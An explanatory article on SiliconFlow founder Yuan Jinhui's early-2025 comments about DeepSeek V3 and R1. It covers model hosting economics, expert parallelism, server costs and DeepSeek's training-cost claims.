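# Yuan Jinhui's commentary on DeepSeek V3 and R1, January–February 2025

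## Who is Yuan Jinhui, and what had DeepSeek just released?

Yuan Jinhui (袁进辉) is a Chinese computer scientist and entrepreneur. He founded and runs SiliconFlow, a Beijing company that hosts other developers' AI models and charges customers to use them. In January and February 2025, two models from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, drew worldwide attention, and Yuan commented on them in interviews and on social media, most notably in a post on 28 January. Few people outside the industry could judge DeepSeek's claims about its engineering and costs. Yuan had worked for more than a decade on the kind of software those claims concerned, and his company had been selling access to DeepSeek's models since 2024.

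### From Microsoft to SiliconFlow

Yuan earned his first degree at Xidian University in 2003 and a doctorate in computer science at Tsinghua University in 2008, according to SiliconFlow's June 2026 application to list its shares in Hong Kong. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *刚刚，中国最大独立Token工厂又融资，年内已融29亿* (2026), says he studied at Tsinghua under Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China.

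From 2013 to 2016 he was a lead researcher at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. He led the development of LightLDA, a system for training topic models, which are statistical models that sort large collections of documents by subject. Training is the one-time computation that produces a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until they fit a body of data. When the data are too large for one machine, engineers have to split the computation across many, and the hard part is keeping machines from sitting idle while they wait for others. SiliconFlow describes LightLDA as the fastest large system of its kind at the time.

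Yuan left to work on the same problem for neural networks. In January 2017 he founded OneFlow, which built a deep learning framework of the same name. Researchers describe a neural network in such a framework, which then trains it across however many chips they have. OneFlow competed with Facebook's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led to a deal to acquire OneFlow. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the food delivery company Meituan, had set up a start-up called Light Year Beyond to build large models in China, and on 27 March 2023 the news site 36Kr reported that it would acquire OneFlow. Pandaily's *Meituan Co-Founder's AI Startup to Acquire OneFlow Technology* called the deal the first acquisition of China's ChatGPT boom. At the end of June, Meituan agreed to buy Light Year Beyond. TMTPost (2023) reported from Meituan's filing that Light Year Beyond held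 46.52 percent of OneFlow by then and Yuan still held 34.63 percent. The OneFlow stake was Light Year Beyond's main asset, alongside about $285 million in net cash.

Two months later, on 29 August 2023, Yuan registered SiliconFlow and subscribed all of its one million yuan of capital himself. Two of his co-founders, the engineer Liu Juncheng and the chief operating officer Zhao Zhen, came from OneFlow. Wang Huiwen, who had bought into OneFlow, invested in SiliconFlow's first funding round that December.

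The new company, SiliconFlow, turned to inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Inference costs money with every request, while training costs money once. Hu points out in *SiliconFlow does AI integration* that the company has never built a large model of its own. It runs models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others.

### What happens to a request

Suppose a small online shoe shop has a chatbot, and a customer asks it, "Can I return shoes I have worn once?" The shop's software adds the returns policy to the question and sends both over the internet to SiliconFlow, along with the name of the model the shop has chosen.

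SiliconFlow's software first cuts the text into tokens. A token is roughly a short word or part of one, and the industry measures and prices model use in tokens. The question and the policy might come to 600 tokens. A scheduling program sends them to a server or group of servers that already has the chosen model loaded. Each server normally holds eight AI chips. The chips process the 600 tokens more or less together, then produce the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. After perhaps 100 tokens the answer is complete and goes back to the shop.

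The shop has bought credit in advance, and SiliconFlow deducts the price of 600 tokens read and 100 tokens written. SiliconFlow launched this service in May 2024. The industry calls it model-as-a-service, or MaaS: customers pay to use a model without owning chips or installing the model themselves.

SiliconFlow owns little of what the shop is using. Most of the tokens it sells come from open-weight models, or "open models" for short, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. (People often call these models open-source, although few developers also publish the training data.) The licences generally allow free commercial use, so SiliconFlow can host these models without paying their developers. It leases computing capacity from cloud companies and other suppliers rather than buying chips.

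Its own contribution is the software that runs the models on the hardware, especially the inference engine. The engine loads a model onto the chips, divides the work among them and decides how users' requests share them. A leased server costs the same per hour however many tokens it produces, so an engine that doubles the output halves the computing cost of each token. A company that rents its hardware and downloads its models has few other ways to get ahead of a competitor.

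### V3 and R1

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023 and paid for it with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded eight years earlier. Unlike SiliconFlow, DeepSeek trains its own models, and it publishes them.

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model that can converse, write and program, on 26 December 2024. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat other open models and roughly matched the best closed ones, whose developers don't publish the parameters. According to DeepSeek's announcement (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, because of a design called mixture-of-experts.

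R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek built it on V3 and trained it further to reason, so that before answering it writes out long working, trying steps and correcting them. DeepSeek (2025) reported performance comparable to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, in mathematics, programming and reasoning tasks. It published R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, alter and resell the model. On the same day it released six much smaller "distilled" models, made by training existing small models on R1's output. Many people who later said they were running R1 on their own machines were running one of these, so engineers began calling the 671-billion-parameter original the "full version".

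DeepSeek's prices drew as much attention as its test results. VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* compared R1's prices with o1's. The table also includes V3's price starting 8 February 2025, which DeepSeek had already announced. All the DeepSeek prices are for text its servers have not recently processed; repeated input costs less.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
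|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | $0.27 | $1.10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| OpenAI o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 |

At these rates, V3's answer to the shoe shop's customer would cost less than three hundredths of a cent, or about 3,700 answers to the dollar. A reasoning model costs more than it first appears from the table, because the tokens it generates while reasoning are also billed. If R1 generated 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its 100-token reply, the answer would cost a little over a quarter of a cent. With o1, the same number of tokens would cost seven and a half cents, about 27 times as much.

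DeepSeek's low price did not prove that its costs were low, since a company can sell below cost. But investors had been assuming that the best models would need ever larger spending on American chips, and this Chinese company was offering a comparable model for a few percent of the price, even though US export rules cut it off from the most advanced of those chips. DeepSeek also put the model into a free assistant for phones and the web. By 27 January the assistant was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and that day shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell by about a sixth. The news story on Fidelity's site, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, attributed the worldwide fall in technology shares to the assistant and to DeepSeek's claim that it ran at a fraction of the usual cost.

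Liang had given two interviews to a Chinese outlet, one in 2023 and one in 2024, and otherwise kept out of public view. DeepSeek did not answer the reporters' request for another interview. This gave outsiders who knew the company's work an opportunity to explain it.

### Yuan's ties to DeepSeek

Yuan knew DeepSeek's models better than most because his company, SiliconFlow, had hosted them. SiliconFlow opened its token service in May 2024, the same month DeepSeek released V2, the predecessor to V3. It hosted V2 early and then the V2.5 update, and for a time it was the only company other than DeepSeek to do so. SiliconFlow ran V2 on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a machine-written summary attached to Caixin's *Boost Inference to Follow in DeepSeek's Footsteps, AI Veteran Tells Chinese Firms* (2025).

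This experience carried over to the newer models because V3 keeps the two main features of V2's design, its division into experts and its compressed memory of the conversation so far, and R1 shares V3's architecture. Yuan's engineers had spent months making this unusual kind of model run efficiently for paying users before the rest of the world took an interest. They had not trained one, though, and hosting a model doesn't reveal its developer's accounts or failed experiments. Yuan is therefore a better source on what DeepSeek's models cost to run than on what they cost to make.

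Liang also showed interest in investing in SiliconFlow, but he and Yuan disagreed over whether to open-source its inference engine, or publish its code for others to use, and the investment did not happen. SiliconFlow still describes the engine as proprietary in its 2026 listing application. It does not list Liang or DeepSeek there among the investors in its seven funding rounds up to June 2026.

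The two companies' businesses may explain the disagreement, though this is an inference and not either man's own account. DeepSeek gave away its models and research papers, and its V3 announcement spoke of an "open-source spirit". A good public engine would have helped spread its models by letting more companies run them cheaply, at no obvious loss to DeepSeek, which did not rely on selling engines for its income. For SiliconFlow, the engine was almost the whole business. Alibaba or any other cloud company could download the same models, and usually had more chips to run them on. If the engine had been public too, SiliconFlow would have had to compete on the price of hardware it did not own. An open engine can still make money, because outside programmers improve it and customers buy support, but SiliconFlow, a start-up in its second year, would have been risking its main asset.

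Yuan was an informed observer with a commercial interest in DeepSeek's popularity. SiliconFlow tells prospective shareholders that its business "substantially relies" on the availability of good open models, and in early 2025 no open models were in greater demand than V3 and R1. By 12 February, Caixin had reported a dramatic surge in the company's users. SiliconFlow says its customers grew from more than 2,400 in 2024 to more than 716,000 in 2025.

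SiliconFlow's valuation also rose. On 16 January 2025, four days before R1 came out, the company signed a funding round that valued it at 985 million yuan, about $135 million. For its next round, signed on 9 May, the starting valuation was 2 billion yuan. SiliconFlow attributes the increase primarily to being the first in the industry to sell R1 and V3 tokens produced on Chinese chips, a service it launched in February. A company seeking investors has reason to credit its own achievements, and the market's mood that spring surely helped, but either way DeepSeek's success raised the value of Yuan's company. Huawei, which makes Ascend, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, had invested in an earlier round through its investment arm, Hubble, so Yuan was not a disinterested judge of Huawei's hardware either.

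Yuan's interests sometimes differed from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek sold tokens from the same models through its own service, and Yuan gained when people wanted those models but bought them elsewhere. DeepSeek's low prices did much to make the models famous, but they also limited what he could earn, because few customers would pay SiliconFlow much more for V3 than DeepSeek charged.

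## What did Yuan post about DeepSeek, and how did it spread?

In his best documented comment on DeepSeek, a social media post on 28 January 2025, Yuan wrote that Liang Wenfeng had advised SiliconFlow to host V3 and to prepare at least 20 H800 servers, ideally 80. Yuan had declined because he thought it was too risky, but in the post he called that a mistake.

### The servers Yuan didn't rent

Nvidia designed the H800 chip for sale in China under the 2022 US export rules. Tighter rules barred its sale there in 2023, so by the time V3 came out, the supply was limited to chips that were already in the country or could be smuggled in.

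With eight chips to a server, Liang's minimum was 160 chips and his ideal was 640. Two servers have enough memory to hold V3, so he was presumably thinking of what it takes to run the model cheaply for many people at once. Even the minimum was a lot of hardware for a start-up. On 26 January, the Chinese investment firm Shixiang held a closed-door discussion of DeepSeek with dozens of AI researchers and investors. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated it in *DeepSeek*, for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Participants estimated that DeepSeek had 10,000 older A100 chips and possibly 3,000 H800s. If the participants were right, Liang's ideal for SiliconFlow was about a fifth of DeepSeek's own H800 count.

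SiliconFlow would have had to pay for those servers whether or not anyone used them, and customers could already buy V3 from DeepSeek at a very low price. Demand was also hard to predict. People in China's AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024, according to Schneider and colleagues, and SiliconFlow had only a few thousand customers.

The Shixiang discussion suggests that other well-informed people would have hesitated too. Six days after R1 came out, participants still saw no large-scale move by developers from closed models to DeepSeek's. The record also includes the point that V2 already met most users' needs. Yuan presumably made his decision weeks earlier, with less information. I'd call it a reasonable decision that turned out badly, though Yuan judged it more harshly.

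By 28 January, the day after Nvidia's shares plunged, it had clearly turned out badly for SiliconFlow. The company had once been almost alone in offering V2, but much larger companies were now offering the new models before it did. That week, Microsoft added R1 to its Azure cloud service and Amazon added it to its own, as Jiang reported in *Tech war* (2025) for the South China Morning Post.

SiliconFlow followed on 1 February, offering both V3 and R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips rather than the H800s Liang had recommended. Jiang wrote that Huawei's cloud unit had worked overtime with SiliconFlow through the Lunar New Year holiday to get the service ready. New Year's Eve fell on 28 January, so Yuan's engineers may well have already been working on the service when he wrote about his missed chance.

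### How good is the evidence for the post?

The post is known from a 36Kr report. The original cannot be found on Weibo, where Yuan reportedly writes as 老师木, or on WeChat, so its exact wording is uncertain. There is no reliable count of how many people read or shared it. No earlier post by Yuan about V3, or separate post about the significance of R1, can be found either.

Yuan told the story again to the magazine China Entrepreneur in August 2025. This shows that he stood by it, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both accounts of the conversation are his. The admission is fairly easy to believe, since founders seldom invent stories in which they ignore good advice and lose business as a result. But the story also flattered Yuan, because in it the most talked-about man in Chinese technology personally advised him on what to buy. The server numbers are the part most likely to have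 been misremembered or rounded.

Yuan's post was also unusual for that week. Schneider and colleagues published their survey of Chinese reactions on the same day, and the executives they quoted were mostly celebrating. Feng Ji, whose studio made the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, called DeepSeek an achievement that would shape the nation's destiny. Zhou Hongyi, who chairs the security company Qihoo 360, expected it to be a key member of a Chinese team of "Avengers" against American dominance in AI. Yuan wrote about a purchasing decision, and his post was more useful for understanding DeepSeek because it gave the DeepSeek founder's estimate of how much hardware a serious host would need.

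The translated record of the Shixiang discussion covers subjects Yuan also discussed, including how DeepSeek saved on hardware and whether demand for computing would keep growing. But the speakers are anonymous, so nothing in it can be credited to him.

### What reached readers in English

SiliconFlow got far more attention in English for the Huawei launch than for anything Yuan had written. Jiang relied on statements from the two companies and did not quote Yuan. The story changed as other sites picked it up.

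SiliconFlow's statement listed V3 at 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens, and R1 at 4 yuan and 16 yuan. Jiang noted that the companies had not specified which Ascend chips they were using. AleksandarK's *Huawei Ascend 910B Accelerators Power Cloud Infrastructure for DeepSeek R1 Inference* retold this on the hardware site TechPowerUp, adding a model number for the chip, credited to the South China Morning Post. It also gave a single price of 1 yuan for input and 4 yuan for output. Those were the input prices for V3 and R1 respectively, so the combination matched neither model.

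The mistake mattered because AleksandarK then compared the result with American companies charging $7 per million tokens for R1. Four yuan is about 50 cents, which would make SiliconFlow's output tokens about thirteen times cheaper. At R1's real output price of 16 yuan, a little over $2, they were between three and four times cheaper. TechRadar also picked up the newspaper's story and presented the partnership as a move that would "further shake Western firms".

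Yuan's own views reached English readers on 12 February in a Caixin article, though its opening did not name him. It cited an "industry veteran" who advised other Chinese companies to strengthen their products' inference capabilities so they could offer more powerful applications. The veteran is almost certainly Yuan, because the photo caption is about the surge in SiliconFlow's users and a machine-written summary alongside the article names him as the company's founder.

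There may be a translation problem in that advice, because the Chinese word 推理 can mean either inference or reasoning, and R1 had just become famous for reasoning. Improving a product's 推理 could mean making it cheaper and faster to run, or making it better at working through hard problems. Caixin's explanation of the term as the way a model generates responses suggests the first meaning, as does Yuan's line of business. But the stated purpose of "more powerful" applications would fit either.

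The machine-written summary introduced a clearer error. Its timeline lists SiliconFlow's service for V3 on Huawei chips under December 2024, the month DeepSeek released the model. Someone who read only the timeline would think Yuan had taken up V3 immediately, but two weeks before the article came out, he had publicly regretted not doing so.

### The funding announcement

Yuan received more publicity on 19 February, when 36Kr published an interview with him and a source at SiliconFlow told the financial news service Yicai that the company had raised more than 100 million yuan, or $13.8 million. In *Chinese AI Infrastructure Startup SiliconFlow Bags USD13.8 Million in Pre-A Fundraiser*, Lv (2025) quoted Yuan as saying that the money would speed up the company's cloud upgrade and commercial expansion, and that SiliconFlow would provide stable, good-value products for developers and businesses.

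TMTPost's *SiliconFlow Secures Pre-A Funding to Accelerate AI Infra Development* gives much the same account but puts the sum at "tens of millions of dollars". Neither article mentions Liang's advice or the servers. English readers who first learned of Yuan from the funding news would have seen a founder whose company was benefiting from DeepSeek, but not that he had initially passed up DeepSeek's most important model.

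A smaller detail was also lost in English. Lv described SiliconFlow as offering "fully functional versions" of R1 and V3. This is almost certainly a translation of 满血版, a video game term for a character at full health that engineers use for the full version of a model. "Fully functional" omits the contrast with the small distilled models, which is why a customer would care about the full version.

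Lv reported in the announcement that demand had grown, with SiliconFlow's token service passing three million users and handling an average of more than 100 billion tokens a day across all its models. At the 700 tokens used for the shoe shop's question and answer, that would be about 140 million requests a day. Most of the three million users were probably not paying, since SiliconFlow counted far fewer customers than that in all of 2025. Even so, with that many people trying its service, SiliconFlow could have used a good number of H800s.

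Investors had a regret similar to Yuan's. Wu Haiyan, a managing partner of China Growth Capital, which led the funding round, told TMTPost that her firm had been following DeepSeek for a long time but "there was no investment opportunity", because DeepSeek had taken no outside money. SiliconFlow gave the firm another way to back Chinese open models. The round was probably the one SiliconFlow had signed on 16 January, before R1 came out. If so, the investors had committed before the rush, and the company announced the deal when almost any connection to DeepSeek was news.

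## What did he say about DeepSeek's engineering and costs, and do the figures hold?

Yuan thought R1 was a large step forward in logical reasoning, and he noted that it showed users its thinking in full. He also considered the full version hard and expensive for other companies to host.

Many people shared the first view in early 2025, though R1 was a bigger step for open models than for the field. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) agreed that R1 matched o1 in reasoning. But they found it worse than o1 in many cases and complained that DeepSeek had left out tests on which it wasn't leading. Google had also released a cheaper reasoning model a month earlier, but few people noticed. The visible thinking was a real difference, because OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary. Developers could see where R1 went wrong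 and train smaller models on its reasoning.

R1's reasoning also means more computation for a hosting company. In the shoe shop example, R1 has to generate eleven times as many tokens as V3 for the same reply.

### Why one server is not enough

V3 and R1 each have 671 billion parameters. Developers often store a parameter in two bytes, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that DeepSeek used a one-byte format for most of V3, which halves the memory needed. At one byte each, the parameters take up about 671 GB. A server with eight H800s, each with 80 GB of memory, has 640 GB. That is about 31 GB too little for the parameters alone, and users' conversations need memory too.

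Adding a second server or using newer chips solves that problem. The default setup in vLLM's *DeepSeek R1*, a guide for a widely used open-source inference engine, runs the full version on one server of eight H200s, which have 141 GB of memory each. Zhao and colleagues mention a machine costing about $10,000 that runs V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second for one person. Yuan's "hard and expensive" makes sense only for a company that has to serve thousands of people at close to DeepSeek's prices.

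The difficulty comes from how chips generate text. To produce a token, a chip reads parameters from memory and then does arithmetic with them. Reading is slower than the arithmetic, but one reading can serve many users if the chip processes their tokens together in a batch, so larger batches make each token cheaper.

V3's design makes it harder to get the benefit of large batches. In 58 of its 61 layers, the model picks eight of 256 experts for each token and adds one shared expert that processes every token, so each token uses only about 37 billion parameters. If 256 users are each waiting for their next token, each of the 256 experts receives an average of only eight tokens, but together the tokens need almost every expert. The chips therefore have to read nearly the whole model, and most of what they read serves only a few users.

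### What expert parallelism changes

Expert parallelism spreads the experts over many chips and sends each token to the chips holding the experts that will process it. To compare a group of two servers with a group of 18, we can assume that each chip serves 100 users in both.

With two servers, there are 16 chips, and each holds 16 of the 256 experts in a layer. The group is working on 1,600 tokens, and each expert receives about 50. With 18 servers, there are 144 chips. Adding 32 duplicates of busy experts brings the total to 288, so each chip holds two, and each expert receives about 400 of the group's 14,400 tokens. A chip does the same amount of expert arithmetic in both groups, because 16 times 50 and 2 times 400 are both 800, but in the larger group it reads only two of these experts from memory instead of 16.

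The larger group also leaves more memory for conversations. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives dimensions that put an expert at about 2.5 GB across all 58 layers, so moving from 16 experts per chip to two frees about 35 GB. V3 compresses its record of a conversation to about 70 KB per token, so each chip can hold more than a hundred extra conversations of 4,000 tokens. This allows a larger batch, which further lowers the cost per token.

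The drawback is heavy network traffic, because in each of the 58 layers a token's data travels to its experts and the results travel back. The H800 was poorly suited to this because, although it computes as fast as Nvidia's H100, according to Patel and colleagues, the export rules left it with slower connections to other chips. Zhao and colleagues calculate that on DeepSeek's network these exchanges alone would limit each user to about 67 tokens per second, even under ideal conditions.

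DeepSeek hid much of the delay by splitting each batch in two, so that the chips could compute on one half while the other half's data was travelling. Popular experts were another problem, because the whole group of chips has to wait for the busiest one. DeepSeek's software tracked demand for each expert and periodically changed which ones it duplicated, for example every ten minutes. In January 2025, a company that wanted to copy all this would have had to write most of the software itself. DeepSeek published several of the main components at the end of February.

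### How many servers does it take?

The smallest setup in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* has four servers for reading prompts and 40 for writing answers. DeepSeek later reduced the 40 to 18, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers from Huawei and SiliconFlow.

Those sizes may explain Liang's advice to get at least 20 servers and ideally 80. Twenty is just short of the 22 in the later arrangement, and 80 is well above the original 44. This is a guess, because Liang's reasoning is not on record. DeepSeek itself used far more than 80 servers. Huanqiu's *DeepSeek再爆猛料* (2025) reported DeepSeek's calculation that its service cost $87,072 a day at $2 per chip-hour, the figure behind its much-discussed 545 percent profit margin. That works out at about 1,800 chips, or 227 servers, on average.

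Other engineers later managed with fewer servers. LMSYS, the group behind the open-source inference engine SGLang, reported in *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) that it ran V3 on 12 servers of H100s and came close to DeepSeek's own speed. Four months later, LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) described a much smaller setup for the H20, a chip with more memory than the H800 but far less computing power. One server processed the prompts and two generated the answers.

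| Set-up | Chip | Servers reading prompts | Servers writing answers | Output tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's later arrangement | H800 | 4 | 18 | 1,850 |
| LMSYS, May 2025 | H100 | 4 | 9 | 2,785 |
| Zuo and colleagues, June 2025 | Ascend 910 | 2 | 20 | 1,943 |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | H20 | 1 | 2 | about 710 |

The speeds are only roughly comparable. DeepSeek's is an average from its live service, while the others come from tests, and LMSYS used shorter prompts in May than in September. LMSYS also tested reading and writing separately, so it could use groups of four and nine servers with only 12 in total.

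The H20 result weakens the case that a host needed dozens of servers. The H20 was also the only China-specific Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could still buy in January 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. But LMSYS could draw on eight more months of software development than Yuan could when he was deciding. Large groups have since become standard. SemiAnalysis lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and hosting companies such as Together AI and Fireworks among those that spread experts widely in production.

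### Did SiliconFlow's output really rise dozens of times?

Yuan claimed that SiliconFlow's output increased dozens-fold after it got expert parallelism working in April 2025. LMSYS measured a much smaller gain with its 12-server system, which generated answers 5.2 times as fast per server as pairs of servers using an older method, and processed prompts up to 3.3 times as fast. LMSYS attributed most of the gain in generation speed to batches four times as large.

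The two claims may have very different starting points. LMSYS was comparing its new method with an engine already tuned for DeepSeek's models. SiliconFlow had put its first V3 and R1 service together over a holiday, on Huawei chips that few people had used for such models. If its output rose thirtyfold and ended near the 1,943 tokens per second per chip that Zuo and colleagues reported in June, it started at about 65. That would be very slow, though plausible for a rushed first version.

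Improvements on this scale can happen when the first version is poor. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reported a hundredfold improvement in 26 days after the release of DeepSeek's V4. Yuan's multiple is therefore believable as a description of SiliconFlow's overall improvement that spring. It probably overstates the gain from expert parallelism alone, because his engineers would have been fixing many other things at the same time. Some of the increase may also have come from better hardware, since the system in the June paper connects 384 Ascend chips through an unusually fast network.

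### The rent for 80 servers

Yuan put the rent for an H800 server at 70,000 to 80,000 yuan a month, and the total for 80 servers at 5 to 6 million yuan. Multiplying the monthly rent by 80 gives 5.6 to 6.4 million yuan, so his figures are consistent enough for numbers quoted in conversation.

One English version of the story gives the rent per card (chip). This must be a mistake, because eighty servers contain 640 chips, which would cost 45 to 51 million yuan a month at that rent.

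DeepSeek's own accounting also suggests that Yuan meant the rent for a server, not a single chip. DeepSeek estimated its training costs by assuming a rent of $2 per H800 per hour, or about $11,700 (85,000 yuan) a month for a server. Yuan's figure works out to $1.64 to $1.88 per chip-hour if it covers a server. If it covers a single chip, it works out to $13 to $15 an hour, about seven times DeepSeek's assumption.

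Renting 80 servers for a year would have cost 67 to 77 million yuan. That would have used up most of the funding round SiliconFlow announced in February, which raised a little over 100 million. Liang's minimum of 20 servers would have cost 17 to 19 million.

The cost per token also depended heavily on the software. At DeepSeek's 1,850 tokens per second per chip, a server rented for 75,000 yuan a month and generating output constantly produces a million tokens for about 2 yuan. If it ran 5.2 times slower, the difference LMSYS found, the cost would be about 10 yuan. Both figures assume constant demand and exclude the servers that process prompts. A host whose servers were busy a tenth of the time would pay about 20 yuan per million tokens even with DeepSeek's software. In January 2025, Yuan didn't have that software and couldn't be sure of demand.

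### What did the models cost to train?

The remarks traced to Yuan concern the cost of running DeepSeek's models. None of them addresses the cost of training, which was the focus of most public debate in the week of his post.

DeepSeek reported that V3's training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. At its assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the cost was $5.576 million. Of this, $5.328 million went on the main stage, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The rest paid for teaching it to handle longer documents and for the final training that turned it into a usable assistant.

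The number of chip-hours is plausible. Zhao and colleagues put V3's computation at about 250 billion arithmetic operations per token of training text, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters on every token. That means each H800 performed about 390 trillion operations per second during V3's main training stage, around two fifths of its rated speed for two-byte arithmetic or a fifth for one-byte, neither of which would be remarkable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts a similar total, about 2.5 million chip-hours, from general formulas for models of this kind.

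The costs left out of the $5.576 million matter more. DeepSeek wrote in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs, but many people who repeated it dropped that qualification. The figure is a notional rent for the chips, so it doesn't show what DeepSeek spent on buying them, and it doesn't include salaries.

Patel and colleagues called the "$6M" headline wrong, comparing it to quoting the price of one part as the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. But those totals cover chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer and used for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training, so the nearly 300-to-one ratio of server cost to the headline figure is a poor guide to what V3 cost. A fairer comparison is with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Patel and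 colleagues say cost tens of millions of dollars to train. By that measure, V3 was several times cheaper, an impressive but not miraculous saving.

The $1.6 billion is also much less certain than the $5.576 million. It depends on Patel and colleagues' belief that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H800, H100 and H20. Guesses in the Shixiang discussion that same week were much lower. DeepSeek has not published an inventory that would settle the question.

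DeepSeek may also have saved money because other companies had developed similar methods first. Chinese industry insiders credited its success to excellent engineering and a "fast follower" advantage, according to Caixin's *China’s DeepSeek Proves Limited Resources Are No Barrier to Catching Up* (2025). A company that already knows a method works can skip some of the failed experiments that led to it. That would reduce the research spending DeepSeek left out of its figure, but not the cost of the final run.

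DeepSeek didn't disclose R1's training cost until September 2025, in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. Jacobs's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reported that the company had used 512 H800s. At $2 per chip-hour, the reported $294,000 pays for about 12 days on that many chips. In January, Patel and colleagues had suspected DeepSeek of keeping quiet about R1's computing needs because they were large enough to reveal how many chips it had. The published figure doesn't support that suspicion, though it may leave out failed attempts, as V3's does. It also covers only the step from V3 to R1. Including V3's training brings the total to about $5.9 million.

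## What did he think DeepSeek meant for open models, start-ups and Chinese chips?

Yuan expected DeepSeek's releases to lead to many more applications built on open models, and he thought a start-up could make money by hosting those models. He said much less on record about China's competition with the United States, although people who wrote about it often cited his company's service on Huawei chips as an example.

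### Did applications multiply?

Developers who build applications such as the shoe shop's chatbot on an open model aren't tied to one supplier. If a host raises its prices, they can move to another or rent chips and run the model themselves. Before R1, they usually had to settle for a weaker model to get that freedom. These developers were also better customers for SiliconFlow than people trying R1 out of curiosity, because a working application sends requests every day.

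In February 2025, SiliconFlow attracted many curious people because DeepSeek's own servers couldn't cope with demand and SiliconFlow was offering the full version. According to 数智研究社's *只卖Token不做大模型* (2026), an analysis of the company's listing application, visits to its website rose nearly fortyfold. SiliconFlow had 127,000 registered users at the end of 2024 and more than three million by 19 February.

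Each new user received a 14-yuan voucher, and another 14 yuan for bringing in a friend. At SiliconFlow's prices for R1, the answer to the shoe shop's customer cost about 0.02 yuan, including the reasoning, so one voucher covered about 700 such answers, and a casual user could go for months without paying anything.

Many of these users soon left for large companies' apps, such as Tencent's Yuanbao. A site designed for developers had little to offer people who just wanted to chat. According to TMTPost's *Tech Giants Incur Hefty Loss by Integrating DeepSeek*, Tencent was also testing free access to the full version of R1 inside WeChat, which nearly everyone in China already had on their phone. *How China's Tech Titans Swallowed Their Pride and Embraced DeepSeek* (Osawa, Liu and Yang, 2025) reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu had also adopted DeepSeek's technology.

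SiliconFlow's traffic kept growing anyway. 中新经纬's *“AI卖水人”拟上市* (2026) cites growth rates from the listing application that imply about 48 billion tokens a day in December 2024 and 163 billion in December 2025. The company was already handling more than 100 billion by mid-February 2025, so close to half of the year's increase came in the first seven weeks. Growth accelerated more sharply later, and daily traffic reached 578.5 billion tokens in April 2026.

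The market grew much faster than SiliconFlow in 2025. 子弹财经's *硅基流动冲刺港股* (2026) reports that the number of tokens supplied in China rose 1,602.6 percent, or about seventeenfold, from 2024 to 2025. SiliconFlow's traffic rose 3.4-fold from December 2024 to December 2025. Annual totals and December averages aren't quite comparable, but the company very probably lost market share in the year it became famous. By spring 2026, China was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day, a thousand times as many as in early 2024, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Goes Out for 10 Hours Amid China's AI Demand Surge* (2026).

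Yuan was clearly right that people would use AI much more. The token counts are weaker evidence that applications multiplied, because one application can use far more tokens than another. 财新网's *硅基流动完成超20亿元B轮融资 智能体催热MaaS赛道* (2026) attributed the surge in business demand to agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and call a model at each step.

They are even weaker evidence for open models. 光锥智能's *拆解硅基流动，独立“卖铲人”的生存之道* (2026) listed ByteDance's Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu as China's three largest token suppliers, with SiliconFlow fourth at 1.5 percent. ByteDance mainly sells its own closed models, so much of the growth did not come from open models. But SiliconFlow had served more than 13,000 business customers by June 2026, so companies were certainly building on open models, even if the largest suppliers had most of the market.

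### Yuan's 40 servers

Yuan argued that hosting could be profitable if the host kept its machines busy. In his example, 40 servers rent for a fixed 3 to 4 million yuan a month and could earn more than 10 million when fully used. At 30 to 40 percent use, they earn enough to cover the rent. Further income goes towards engineers, marketing and eventually profit.

The rent in the example works out at 75,000 to 100,000 yuan per server, a little above the H800 rent he quoted elsewhere. The income depends heavily on which model customers choose. At DeepSeek's speed of 1,850 output tokens per second per chip, 40 servers would generate about 1.56 trillion tokens in a month. At SiliconFlow's launch price for R1 output, 16 yuan per million tokens, those would sell for 25 million yuan. At 2 yuan, the launch price for V3 output, they would bring in only about 3 million, barely enough to pay the rent.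 (This leaves out income from input tokens and the servers needed to process prompts.)

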